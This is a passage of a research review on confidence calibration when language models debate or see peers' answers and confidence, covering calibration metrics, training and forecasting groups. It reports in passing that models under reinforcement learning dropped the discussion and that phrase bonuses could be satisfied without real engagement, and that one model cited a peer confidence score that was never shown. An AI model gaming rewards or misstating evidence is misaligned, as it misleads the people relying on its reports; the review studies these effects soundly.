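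Some of the gain seems to depend on the scores themselves. The raw and corrected versions used the same instruction, yet on MMLU raw output probability gave about 3 points less than corrected output probability, and with Phi it gave no gain. Lin and Hooi looked at questions where one model was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. With Phi on MMLU, the right model had the higher corrected score in 67% of these cases before the debate and 58% after one round. For raw scores, the figures were 61% and 27%, so choosing the answer with the higher raw score after one round would have been wrong in nearly three-quarters of the remaining cases. Those cases were probably harder than average, because the models still disagreed after the first round.

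Raw confidence scores from two models are hard to compare because each model uses its own scale. If one model gives 95 to nearly everything and another seldom goes above 80, choosing the higher score is not a reliable way to find the better answer. Fitting a separate curve for each model makes the scores comparable by converting them to estimates of how often that model is right. However, raw stated confidence did nearly as well as the corrected version on MMLU and MATH, so the correction is not always needed for accuracy.

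A published transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether a peer's reasoning or its confidence changed a model's answer. Asked which crops the Neolithic Yangshao culture of China grew, GPT-4o-mini chose a list that included maize, with a confidence score of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and pointed out that maize came from the Americas. That argument would have been enough to rule out GPT-4o-mini's first answer, but when GPT-4o-mini switched to Llama's answer, it cited both the argument and the scores. In the last round it justified its answer by Llama's "high confidence score of 92", although the scores on display were 85 and 84.

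This study also reports ECE, unlike most work on shared confidence. The debate left raw stated confidence about as miscalibrated as before on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, although accuracy was higher. On MMLU, ECE was 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini alone, 0.152 for Llama alone, and 0.136 for the pair's answers after the debate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding figures were 0.193, 0.253, and 0.217. On BIGGSM with Llama, ECE fell from 0.574 and 0.689 to 0.370, which is still very poor.

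The corrections fitted before the debate were not always accurate after it. After Platt scaling, stated confidence on BIG-Bench Hard had an ECE of 0.018 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.033 for Llama when they answered alone. With the same curves, the ECE after the debate was 0.117. On BIGGSM, it rose from 0.021 and 0.040 to 0.226. The curves for output probability stayed more accurate, with an ECE of 0.006 after the debate on BIG-Bench Hard. Hu and Su's coverage guarantee failed for a similar reason.

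These before-and-after comparisons are rough. The first-round figures come from the same questions that Lin and Hooi used to fit the curves, which makes calibration look better than it is. The second-round figures describe whichever answer had the higher score, and picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to select overestimates. Most importantly, Lin and Hooi give no ECE for the debates without displayed confidence, though they could have computed one from output probability, which can be read without displaying it. Without that ECE, we cannot tell whether the display itself improved or harmed calibration.

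### Training models to state and use confidence

Instead of correcting scores from outside, Zhu and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to state better ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* is the stated confidence rescaled from 0–10 to lie between 0 and 1, the reward for confidence is proportional to

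$$r = z\ln w + (1-z)\ln(1-w)$$

This is log loss with the sign reversed. A model that is right with probability *q* scores *q* ln *w* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *w*) on average. The derivative with respect to *w* is *q*/*w* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *w*), which is zero when *w* = *q*, so the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being right.

Training became more stable when Zhu and colleagues selected harder questions, which the models got right about half the time. On an ordinary mix, the models were usually right and stated a confidence of 10 out of 10, so nearly all the responses earned the same reward and provided little training signal. When the models answered the harder kind of question alone, Llama's ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.167 and its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.76. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.153 and its AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Accuracy hardly changed. The reported Brier scores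 fell to 0.07 and 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with those AUROCs and an accuracy near 50%, so the ECE and AUROC figures are the safer evidence.

A second stage trained the models to revise after reading peers' reasoning, answers and confidence. The main reward was for a correct final answer, with a smaller one for calibrated confidence. Neither reward refers to the peers' confidence, so a model learns to use it only if that makes its own answers more often right or its own confidence more accurate. During training, the models began to skip the discussion and output only an answer. Zhu and colleagues responded by adding a bonus for phrases that suggest engagement, such as "I agree" and "skeptical", but a model can produce these without weighing anyone's confidence.

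They also offer a theoretical reason to expect gains. In the urn model of Choi and colleagues, each agent adds one ball for every answer it sees, and the average belief in the right answer stays the same. If agents instead add balls in proportion to confidence, the average rises, provided that right answers come with more confidence than wrong ones. For example, if the urn has 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and five agents state 0.8 confidence when right and 0.6 when wrong, the expected share for the right answer rises from 70% to 71.5% in one round. If those confidences are swapped, it falls to 68.5%.

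The theorem requires discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) but not calibration. Agents that state 0.99 when right and 0.95 when wrong would still improve, but more slowly, and they would remain badly overconfident if they were often wrong. The difference in confidence must also hold between right and wrong answers to the same question. Higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones isn't enough.

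The main ablation removed the reward for confidence but still trained the models to choose the best answer from a group. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers, the version with the confidence reward was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. When only the version without the reward had the varied start, it was ahead in 5 of the 16 comparisons, although Zhu and colleagues write that confidence training wins on every dataset even without the varied start.

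This ablation doesn't isolate the effect of seeing peers' confidence either. The version without the confidence reward apparently also had no confidence scores in its prompts, so the models' training, whether they stated their confidence and whether they saw their peers' all changed at once. Hiding the peers' scores from models already trained to use them would have been more informative. Zhu and colleagues report calibration only for models that answer alone, so the gains they report after debate are in accuracy.

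*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies similar training to systems in which one model hands its answer to the next. It reports that changing the first model's confidence measurably affects the second model's decisions. This at least suggests that trained models do not ignore the confidence they are given.

### Votes with and without reasons

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, showed peer reasoning in some conditions and hid it in others. They also report that GPT-4o-mini changes its answer most often when its own confidence is low and its "perceived confidence" in the peer is high. Perceived confidence is the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer before seeing the peer. The term is misleading because the model never saw a confidence score.

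In the planet example, the model answering alone gives Jupiter a probability of 0.70, Saturn 0.23 and Earth 0.03. Its perceived confidence is therefore 0.23 in a peer that chooses Saturn and 0.03 in one that chooses Earth. Across six benchmarks, three of them about opinions, GPT-4o-mini changed 48% of its answers when the peer chose the option GPT-4o-mini found second most probable, and 29% when the peer chose the one it found least probable.

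An ideal reasoner would show the same pattern. Suppose the peer is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three planets. Its vote then multiplies the odds of its chosen planet against any other by 0.80/0.067, or 12. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 and Saturn 0.23, a peer vote for Saturn makes the odds about 4 to 1 in Saturn's favour, so the model should switch. It should not switch after a vote for Earth, which starts at 0.03, because the odds for Earth would still be only about 1 to 2. The relationship between confidence and changes of answer is therefore not a sign of irrational herding. Models can still switch too often, and Cho and colleagues found that accuracy fell on factual questions when the peer chose the second most probable option.

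Labels that hinted at the peer's reliability also affected how often the model changed its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini changed 72% of its answers when the peer was described as an expert in the relevant field and 46% when it was described as an expert in another field. In both cases the peer gave the model's second choice, so the label contained no information about whether that choice was right.

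To test the effect of reasoning, Cho and colleagues showed the same mix of agreeing and disagreeing peers in several formats. On factual questions, GPT-4o-mini changed 21% of its answers when it saw each peer's vote and 30% when each vote came with a reason. On opinion questions, the rates were 28% and 30%. Reasons also weakened the influence of how many peers agreed or disagreed. On factual questions, the correlation between changing an answer and the margin of agreeing over disagreeing peers was −0.14 with individual votes and −0.07 with reasons. It was strongest, at −0.37, when the prompt gave only the percentage of peers behind each answer.

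We would expect this if the model judged arguments on their merits, but also if any fluent argument could persuade it. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know whether the new answers were correct. Hao and colleagues, who did measure accuracy, found a smaller increase in answer changes when they added reasoning to the votes.

Cho and colleagues had five copies of GPT-4o-mini answer 500 MMLU-Pro questions on which the model's first answer was uncertain, then see each other's answers and revise their own. In one condition, the peers were described as having graduate degrees and gave reasons, and the disagreeing peers came first. In another, they were described as having high-school diplomas and gave only votes, and the agreeing peers came first. A group counted as right only if all five copies agreed on the right answer, so the results measure calibration indirectly, through how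 far unanimity can be trusted.

| | Groups that agreed | Groups that agreed and were right | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers without step-by-step reasoning, no peers | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no peers | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| Peers with reasons and graduate degrees | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| Peers with votes and high-school diplomas | 69% | 16% | 23% |

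When the copies gave first answers without step-by-step reasoning, they rarely agreed and were usually wrong when they did. After they saw votes, they agreed about five times as often, but their unanimous answers were no more likely to be right. After they saw reasons, a unanimous answer was right about half the time. Copies that reasoned step by step without seeing any peer agreed less often than the groups with peers but were usually right when they did, so part of the benefit of reasons may come from the reasoning itself rather than from peers. A user who treats a unanimous answer as confident would be overconfident in both conditions with peers, and much more so with votes alone. Because the degrees and the order changed along with the reasons, the table can't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning. Unanimity also doesn't measure the confidence each copy would have stated.

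### What a raw score is worth

Whether a model should respond to a peer's confidence depends on how informative that confidence is. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*. In each round of the system they studied, every model privately gives an answer and a confidence score, and the most confident model writes a message for all to read. The other models never see the scores, so the study doesn't test how seeing a peer's confidence affects a model, but it does show what scores they would have seen.

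The main data come from three copies of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b working on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma 4 31B and with multiple-choice questions in biology. The last two columns give the share of rounds in which the most confident model and a randomly chosen model, respectively, had the right answer.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Most confident | Random |
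|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 79% | 52% | 0.278 | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 73% | 59% | 0.167 | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma, biology | 88% | 49% | 0.438 | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 84% | 49% | 0.443 | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

Picking the most confident model beat picking at random only in the first row, and by less than a point. It was 11 points worse than picking at random for Gemma on mathematics, where confidence was slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

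An AUROC of 0.72 brought almost no benefit because AUROC here compares answers to different problems. All three copies tend to be confident and right on an easy problem, and doubtful and wrong on a hard one, which raises AUROC but doesn't help anyone choose between them. When Jiang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same problem in the same round, the corresponding figure was 0.57. Such a choice seldom arose, since only about 1,200 of 11,100 rounds contained both a right and a wrong answer.

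A peer's confidence score could therefore help calibration even where it can't help a model choose an answer. If several peers report low confidence, the question is probably hard, and the model should lower its own confidence. Copies of the same model would add little, because the model's own confidence already reflects much of the same difficulty, so a different model that finds different questions hard would be more useful.

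A reader must correct the scores' scale before using them this way. If a model is 70% confident in one of two possible answers and an independent peer reports 79% confidence in the same answer, taking the peer's figure at face value moves the model to 90%. If the peer is actually right 52% of the time, the model should move only to 72%. On mathematics, the raw gpt-oss scores partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but their Brier score was 0.302, worse than the 0.25 from stating 52% every time.

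The correction takes little effort if someone has questions with known answers. Jiang and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as stated confidence rises. On answers not used to fit the curve, ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008 and the Brier score fell to 0.208. Before the correction, 75% of answers had a confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. Afterwards, only 14% of answers reached that level, and 91% of those were right.

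The same method brought Gemma's ECE on mathematics down to 0.001, but AUROC was still only 0.53. A peer with these scores would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence would barely help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, as with the constant 60% in the twenty-question example. Correcting the scale can fix confidence scores that are too high or too low, but it cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

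A score can also become attached to the wrong answer. In the mathematics debates with gpt-oss, the chosen model's public message gave a different answer from its private one in 20% of cases. Most of these new answers had not appeared earlier in the conversation. If the system had displayed the private score beside the public message, one score in five would have referred to a different answer from the one shown.

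In later rounds, each peer's confidence also partly reflects what it has read from the others. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that stated confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended in a right one. A correction fitted to first-round answers would miss that change, as Lin and Hooi's curves for stated confidence often did. A displayed score is therefore most useful in the first exchange, when the peer's confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question and the score has been corrected using that peer's own record.

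## Debates in which models exchange reasons

In most debates between language models, each model reads its peers' answers and reasons together, and often their confidence too. These debates resemble the systems engineers build more closely than scripted panels do, but it is harder to tell which part of a message changed a model's confidence. Calibration improved after the debate in some experiments, but in others the models became more confident in wrong answers.

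### Collaborative Calibration

Yang and colleagues reported an early favourable result with Collaborative Calibration, the method behind their claim that deliberation improves calibration. In the first of its two stages, six agents (copies of a model with their own instructions) answer a question separately. Two run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2022, two on Mistral-7B and two on a Cohere model. Some reason step by step, while others write a program or note down background knowledge before answering. The system chooses these techniques by testing them on questions with known answers. Each answer's score is the agent's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong, and the system drops any technique that averages below 0.2.

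GPT-3.5 then groups the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose the question asks which element chemists discovered in 1898 and named after the Greek word for "new". Four agents might answer neon with an average confidence of 80%, and two might answer xenon with an average of 60%. In the second stage, six new copies of GPT-3.5 take over, and the system assigns neon to four of them and xenon to two:

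1. Each copy writes a short argument for its assigned answer.
2. Other copies rate the argument for consistency, clarity and conciseness. They also list its premises, and an agent with a search engine checks the doubtful ones.
3. Each copy reads one argument for its answer and one against it, along with the ratings, the comments and the number of copies on each side.
4. It chooses a final answer and explains whether its confidence should change.
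5. In a separate call, it reads that explanation and states a new confidence.

A majority vote decides the group's answer, and the system averages the copies' confidence. The table compares this method with six independent samples from GPT-3.5 alone. Lower scores are better.

| | ECE, six samples | ECE, deliberation | Brier, six samples | Brier, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
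| Date calculations | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |

Deliberation had a lower ECE than every baseline in the study on the first four tasks, but the best Brier score only on the first two. On science and ambiguous questions, the copies' confidence was closer to their accuracy, yet their Brier score was worse. The copies must therefore have been less accurate than the six samples, or their confidence must have distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

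Deliberation probably contributed little to the large gain on school mathematics. An ECE of 0.657 means the six samples were probably right on at most about a third of the questions, whereas the agents in the first stage could reason step by step and write programs. Another baseline, which also sampled GPT-3.5 repeatedly and averaged its stated confidence without deliberation, had an ECE of 0.093 on the same task. With 300 questions, the difference between that and the 0.086 reached with deliberation is too small to mean much.

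Yang and colleagues compared calibration before and after the second stage only on TriviaQA, and report that both ECE and the Brier score fell significantly. This is the most direct evidence for deliberation, but the "before" scores pool the confidence of three different models and the "after" scores come from GPT-3.5 alone, so the comparison doesn't follow one model through two rounds. The study also had no control in which the GPT-3.5 copies reconsidered their assigned answers without reading any arguments. And on TriviaQA, six separate samples had better scores than the full method, so deliberation may mainly have made up for a weak first stage.

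Even if the second stage produced the improvement, the votes could explain it as well as the reasons could, because each copy is shown how many others agree with it. In one example, a copy kept its confidence in an answer about fungal reproduction because the group was unanimous. Since the system had assigned the answers, the unanimity only reflected agreement among the first-stage agents. In another example, a copy raised its confidence from 0.60 and cited both a well-rated argument and majority support.

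### Two models and one exchange

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) ran something closer to a plain two-round test in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. They used 30 pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, six pairs for each of five benchmarks. Each model answered a question, explained its answer and gave its confidence. It then read the other model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and answered again.

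Confidence was measured either by averaging three ratings out of ten or from output probability. These values were then corrected with curves fitted to separate questions, so the Brier scores below, which are for stated confidence, show how useful it could be after correction rather than how well calibrated the raw numbers were. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, VAST and EZStance ask whether an author supports or opposes something, and HatEval asks whether a message is hate speech. Changes in accuracy are given in points of F1, a related measure.

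| | Accuracy change, debate on every question | Accuracy change, debate only after disagreement | Brier, first answers | Brier, debate on every question | Brier, debate only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −4.8 | −0.2 | 0.149 | 0.169 | 0.139 |
| VAST | −6.0 | −2.2 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.206 |
| EZStance | −8.2 | −0.6 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| HatEval | −3.3 | +4.8 | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.241 |
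| MMLU, college subjects | +4.4 | +3.1 | 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.231 |

Debate on every question clearly improved the Brier score only on MMLU, and clearly worsened it on BoolQ. Results with output probability were similar. The score rose from 0.154 to 0.174 on BoolQ, worsening, and fell from 0.242 to 0.227 on MMLU, improving.

The two forms of debate differ only on questions where the models' first answers matched. On four of the five benchmarks, debating those questions too lowered scores by 4 to 8 points. A model whose peer agrees with it has no different answer to copy, so deference to the peer's answer can't easily explain these losses. Elahi and colleagues told each model that it was debating another agent and asked it to evaluate that agent's reasoning, which may have suggested that something was wrong. Being asked again could have had the same effect, and they did not control for this.

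Developers can recalibrate a model's confidence after a debate by fitting correction curves to answers from the debate itself. In Lin and Hooi's experiment, curves fitted to answers the models had given alone often failed after the debate. Elahi and colleagues fitted separate curves to second-round answers, and the ECE of those answers was then between 0.012 and 0.050 on every benchmark. Fitting such curves requires questions with known answers that the models have already debated.

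### Combining the four estimates

After one exchange, each of the two models has given two answers, each with a confidence. Elahi and colleagues combined these four answers into one. Their method uses a model's second answer only if the model's confidence rose by more than a fitted threshold, measured in log odds, and otherwise uses the first. It then treats the two selected answers as independent. If they match, it multiplies their odds. If they differ, it chooses the more confident answer and divides its odds by the other's. For confidences of 70% and 80%, this gives 90% when the answers match and 63% when they differ, as in the earlier example.

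The combined confidence was too high. ECE averaged 0.100 with output probability and 0.112 with stated confidence, although each model's scores had been close to calibrated before the combination. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by raising the combined odds to a power *w*, fitted to separate questions:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \left(\frac{c_1}{1-c_1}\times\frac{c_2}{1-c_2}\right)^{w}$$

A value of 1 corresponds to independent models, and a lower value means that they partly repeat the same evidence. The fitted *w* was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At the median, the 90% in the example becomes 81% and the 63% becomes 59%. The correction reduced the average ECE to 0.055 and 0.063.

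Elahi and colleagues attribute the overlap to the exchange between the models, but much of it may have existed before the exchange. With the error correlation that Kohli measured, two judges who never communicate count as 1.44 effective votes, or 0.72 each, which is not far from 0.65. To isolate the effect of the exchange, Elahi and colleagues would have to compare the fitted *w* for first-round answers with that for second-round answers.

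Even after this correction, the combined confidence had a higher ECE than one model's corrected second answer, whose ECE averaged about 0.03. But the combined confidence had a better Brier score on every benchmark except MMLU, so it separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to make up for its poorer calibration.

Most of this benefit seems to come from combining two models' answers rather than from the exchange between them. Elahi and colleagues also tested a version that combined the two models' first answers without any exchange. With output probability, the median difference in Brier score between this version and the full method rounded to zero and was not statistically significant. With stated confidence, the full method was better by a median of 0.0005. When they kept the exchange but reported only one model's answer, the loss was about ten times as large, at 0.005 to 0.006.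 They conclude that both steps are needed, but these figures suggest that the exchange contributed very little. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found that voting on first answers was more accurate than debate.

### Debate, re-asking and irrelevant text

The studies above can't show how much of a change between rounds comes from being asked again. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included that control and a second one for the effect of a longer prompt. They ran groups of ten copies of the same small model on two difficult benchmarks. GSM-Hard is school mathematics with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard consists of questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Every copy answered once and then revised its answer twice, in one of three conditions:

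- In the **debate**, it read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the nine other copies.
- In the **re-asking control**, it saw only its own previous answer, under the same kind of revision prompt.
- In the **irrelevant-text control**, it read reasoning that copies had written about other problems.

The table gives overconfidence (mean confidence minus accuracy) and the gap between mean confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. Both are measured after the final round, in percentage points.

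| | Overconfidence: re-asking | Overconfidence: irrelevant text | Overconfidence: debate | Right–wrong gap: re-asking | Right–wrong gap: irrelevant text | Right–wrong gap: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.7 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 60.6 | 73.5 | 83.7 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
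| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 34.7 | 37.6 | 39.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 45.7 | 40.9 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Overconfidence was higher after debate than after re-asking in three of the six rows and lower in the other three. The models' mean confidence differed by at most 1.6 points between debate and re-asking, so nearly all the differences in overconfidence come from differences in accuracy.

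The worst case was Ministral on mathematics, which ended the debate with a mean confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 14.4%. After re-asking alone, its confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 37.3%. Adding irrelevant text lowered its accuracy to 25.3%, about half as large a drop as the debate caused. Ministral's copies gave the most common peer answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with each other less after the debate than after re-asking, so they were not simply following the majority. The extra text seems to have disrupted Ministral's calculations without making it less confident.

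In all six rows, the gap between confidence in right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after re-asking. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy, which they say raises confidence whether or not an answer is right. But irrelevant text also reduced the gap in every row, and by about as much, so agreement with peers is unlikely to be the main cause. A longer prompt, or one full of confident reasoning on any subject, could explain the result.

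These gaps are also a coarse measure of discrimination. In the first round, 79% to 96% of the copies' confidence scores were exactly 100, depending on the model, so the gap comes from the small share of answers with lower scores. Most rows use only 100 questions, each run three times, and the study gives no margin of error for the gaps. The gap was smaller in all six rows, which is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

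In the first round, the gap was 1.6 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama, apparently on the mathematics problems. It rose to 2.4 and 7.4 after the debate, but to 3.4 and 9.3 when the same models reconsidered alone. On this evidence, reading peers' responses led to less improvement than re-asking alone. Without the re-asking control, one could have concluded that the debate had helped.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

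If a user runs several copies of a model, the share that give the same answer can serve as a measure of confidence instead of the number each copy states. Debate makes this measure much less reliable. When Llama's copies reconsidered the mathematics problems alone, an average of 46.5% gave the most common answer, and the group's answer was right 41.0% of the time. After a debate, agreement rose to 67.6% but accuracy was 39.3%, so agreement exceeded accuracy by about 28 points instead of 6.

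Across all six combinations of model and benchmark, the same calculation gives an average excess of 27 points after debate, compared with 12 to 13 points in each of the two controls. The excess was largest after debate in every combination. Irrelevant text did not have this effect, so the content of the peers' messages does seem to matter here. The copies moved towards each other's answers, so their agreement was no longer evidence from separate attempts at the problem.

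The effect also grew with the number of peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna had each copy of Qwen read two, four or nine of the others. On MMLU-Hard, agreement in the final round was 81.6% with two peers and 90.1% with nine, but accuracy was 60.7% in both cases. With more peers, a user who relied on agreement would have become more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

Each copy saw its peers' votes, reasons and confidence together, with the most confident peer listed first, so these results don't separate the effects of the three. The confidence scores probably mattered least, because in more than half of the groups of Qwen or Ministral copies, every copy stated the same confidence.

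Some apparent effects of debate can also come from limits on response length. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each response to 350 tokens, Ministral's accuracy on MMLU-Hard was 40.7% after debate and 67.0% after re-asking. Peer reasoning had led the model to write longer responses, and by the last round the limit cut off 82% of them before they reached an answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, accuracy after debate was 62.0%, about 3 points below re-asking at the same limit.

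All of these groups used small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Recent GPT models became less overconfident in the experiment by Jawaid and colleagues. They also had different models as peers, which may have information that a copy lacks.

### Confidence over several rounds

In longer debates, models often become more confident as the discussion goes on. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers 7,300 runs of debate systems, most with three to seven agents and up to five rounds. The agents answered alone in the first round, then read each other's answers, confidence and explanations in later rounds. As mentioned earlier, their stated confidence rose by about 10.5 points in debates that reached a wrong answer and 5.5 points in debates that reached a right one.

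If confidence rose 5 points more in debates that ended with a wrong answer than in those that ended with a right one, it was harder to tell the two apart by confidence at the end than at the start. Part of the difference may arise because debates that end with a right answer probably start with higher confidence, which leaves less room for it to rise. But a user who sees only the final confidence would still have more trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

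The agents may not have become more overconfident on average, because accuracy rose too. On the six datasets that didn't involve coding, the majority answer among the agents' first responses was right in 39% of debates, and the final answer was right in 56%. Weighted by that share of right answers, the two increases in confidence average about 8 points, while accuracy rose by 17. If all these figures describe the same debates, average overconfidence fell by about 9 points even as discrimination got worse. This is a rough estimate, and peers may not have caused the improvement, since some of the agents also had search tools or a supervisor.

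It isn't clear from the study that a user could spot a wrong answer by how quickly the agents agreed. Language models that annotated the debates found "premature consensus" in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. However, the procedure for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, whereas the annotators of successful debates did not know the outcome. In a separate sample of 304 debates, the annotator never knew the outcome, and each question had one debate that reached the right answer and one that didn't. Premature consensus was about equally common in both groups.

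The study also cannot show what made confidence rise. As agents converge, each sees more votes and arguments for its answer and higher confidence from its peers. Any of these could raise its own confidence, as could another chance to think about the question. The debates usually stopped when the agents agreed, so each agent tended to have the most support in the final round.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) reports debates between two models about cause and effect, in which a model became more confident after the other persuaded it to change its answer. This increase may be justified, because an argument can support a larger change than a peer's answer alone. For example, if the peer points out that the model has confused a cause with its effect, the model may have good reason to be surer of the new answer than it was of the old one. The increase would be a mistake if the model had learned only that a better-informed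 peer disagreed, because the disagreement should leave it less sure of the new answer than the peer was. To decide whether the increase is justified, we would need to know how often the new answers are right at the confidence the models state.

### When the peers have no new evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied agents that could learn almost nothing from each other. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, a recent OpenAI model, judged whether a given text supported a claim. Ji told one copy to look for contradictions, one to accept support even if the wording differed, and one to check details such as names and quantities. All three read the same text, gave a verdict and a confidence level, read each other's arguments, and then gave a second verdict. Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets and ran each example six times, once for each order in which the copies could speak.

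The second-round arguments mostly repeated those from the first. Ji measured how much each one differed in meaning from everything said in the first round, and the median was 0.068 on a scale where 0 means no difference. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. The copy that accepted different wording and the one that checked details had an error correlation of 0.86, more than twice the average among Kohli's judges. By Kohli's formula, these two copies count as 1.08 independent votes.

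After the exchange, confidence was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to a still weak 0.606. Ji did not ask the copies to reconsider without seeing each other's arguments, so re-asking alone could account for some or all of the gain. An accuracy test on one dataset comes closest to such a control. The group was right 83.6% of the time when the copies could see the first round and 78.8% when they could not. But hiding the first round removed each copy's own argument as well as its peers', so we can't tell which helped.

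The copies' second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with their first-round confidence (0.69) than with being right (0.10). An ideal reasoner should also hardly change its confidence when its peers have read the same text and offer no new argument. But the copies' first-round confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, so holding on to it left their second-round confidence a poor guide to whether they were right.

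Ji reports accuracy at some confidence levels but not ECE. Verdicts with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, which is close to calibrated. Those with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, so they were overconfident by more than 30 points. A user who checked only the less confident verdicts would have missed many errors.

Ji also reports that the group was up to 8.5 points more accurate than a single model on one dataset and 4.4 points less accurate on another. These figures don't measure the effect of debate, because the single model, GPT-5 mini, was different from the models in the group. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on three of the datasets, the 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

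### Debates that only one side can win

Most tests of calibration need an answer key. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, did without one by having two models argue opposite sides of a policy question and privately estimate their chances of winning. If exactly one side wins, the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If both estimates are 75%, the models are overconfident by an average of 25 points, whichever wins.

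Prasad and Nguyen found that both sides often rated themselves the likely winner, and that their confidence rose as the debate went on. New arguments can't justify a rise on both sides, because anything that improves one side's chances must reduce the other's by the same amount. The result is therefore clear evidence that exchanging arguments can make calibration worse. In debates about facts, by contrast, a shared rise in confidence may be justified if the models are converging on the right answer.

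It is less clear how far this applies to models trying to answer a question. The debaters had to defend an assigned side, and their confidence was about winning, which also depends on how well each side argues. A model that has just written several speeches for one side may find its own arguments more convincing than a neutral reader would. Each model also reads the other side's arguments and writes its own in every round, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

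Collaborative Calibration also assigns answers and asks copies of a model to defend them, but it shows each copy a rated opposing argument and lets it abandon its answer before stating its final confidence. These steps might explain why the method's results were better, but Yang and colleagues did not test this by removing them one at a time.

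## Forecasting groups that see each other's probabilities and reasons

Forecasting suits the two-round test because the answer is a probability. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that new US jobless claims will exceed 220,000 in a given week, which can later be checked against the official figure. Both of the model's forecasts concern the same event, so its confidence can't refer to a different answer in the second round. If the event happens after the models' training data ends, neither the model nor its peers can have memorised the outcome. Answering 50% every time is an obvious benchmark, since it gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69 whatever happens.

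An early experiment used people as the peers. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median forecast of a human crowd and asked them to forecast again. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate. Averaging amounts to moving halfway to the median on every question, so the models would have done better by following that fixed rule. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether calibration improved.

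### Mixed groups and groups of copies

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran the closest forecasting equivalent of the two-round test. Groups of three models answered each of 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A mixed group had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each of the other groups had three copies of one of these models.

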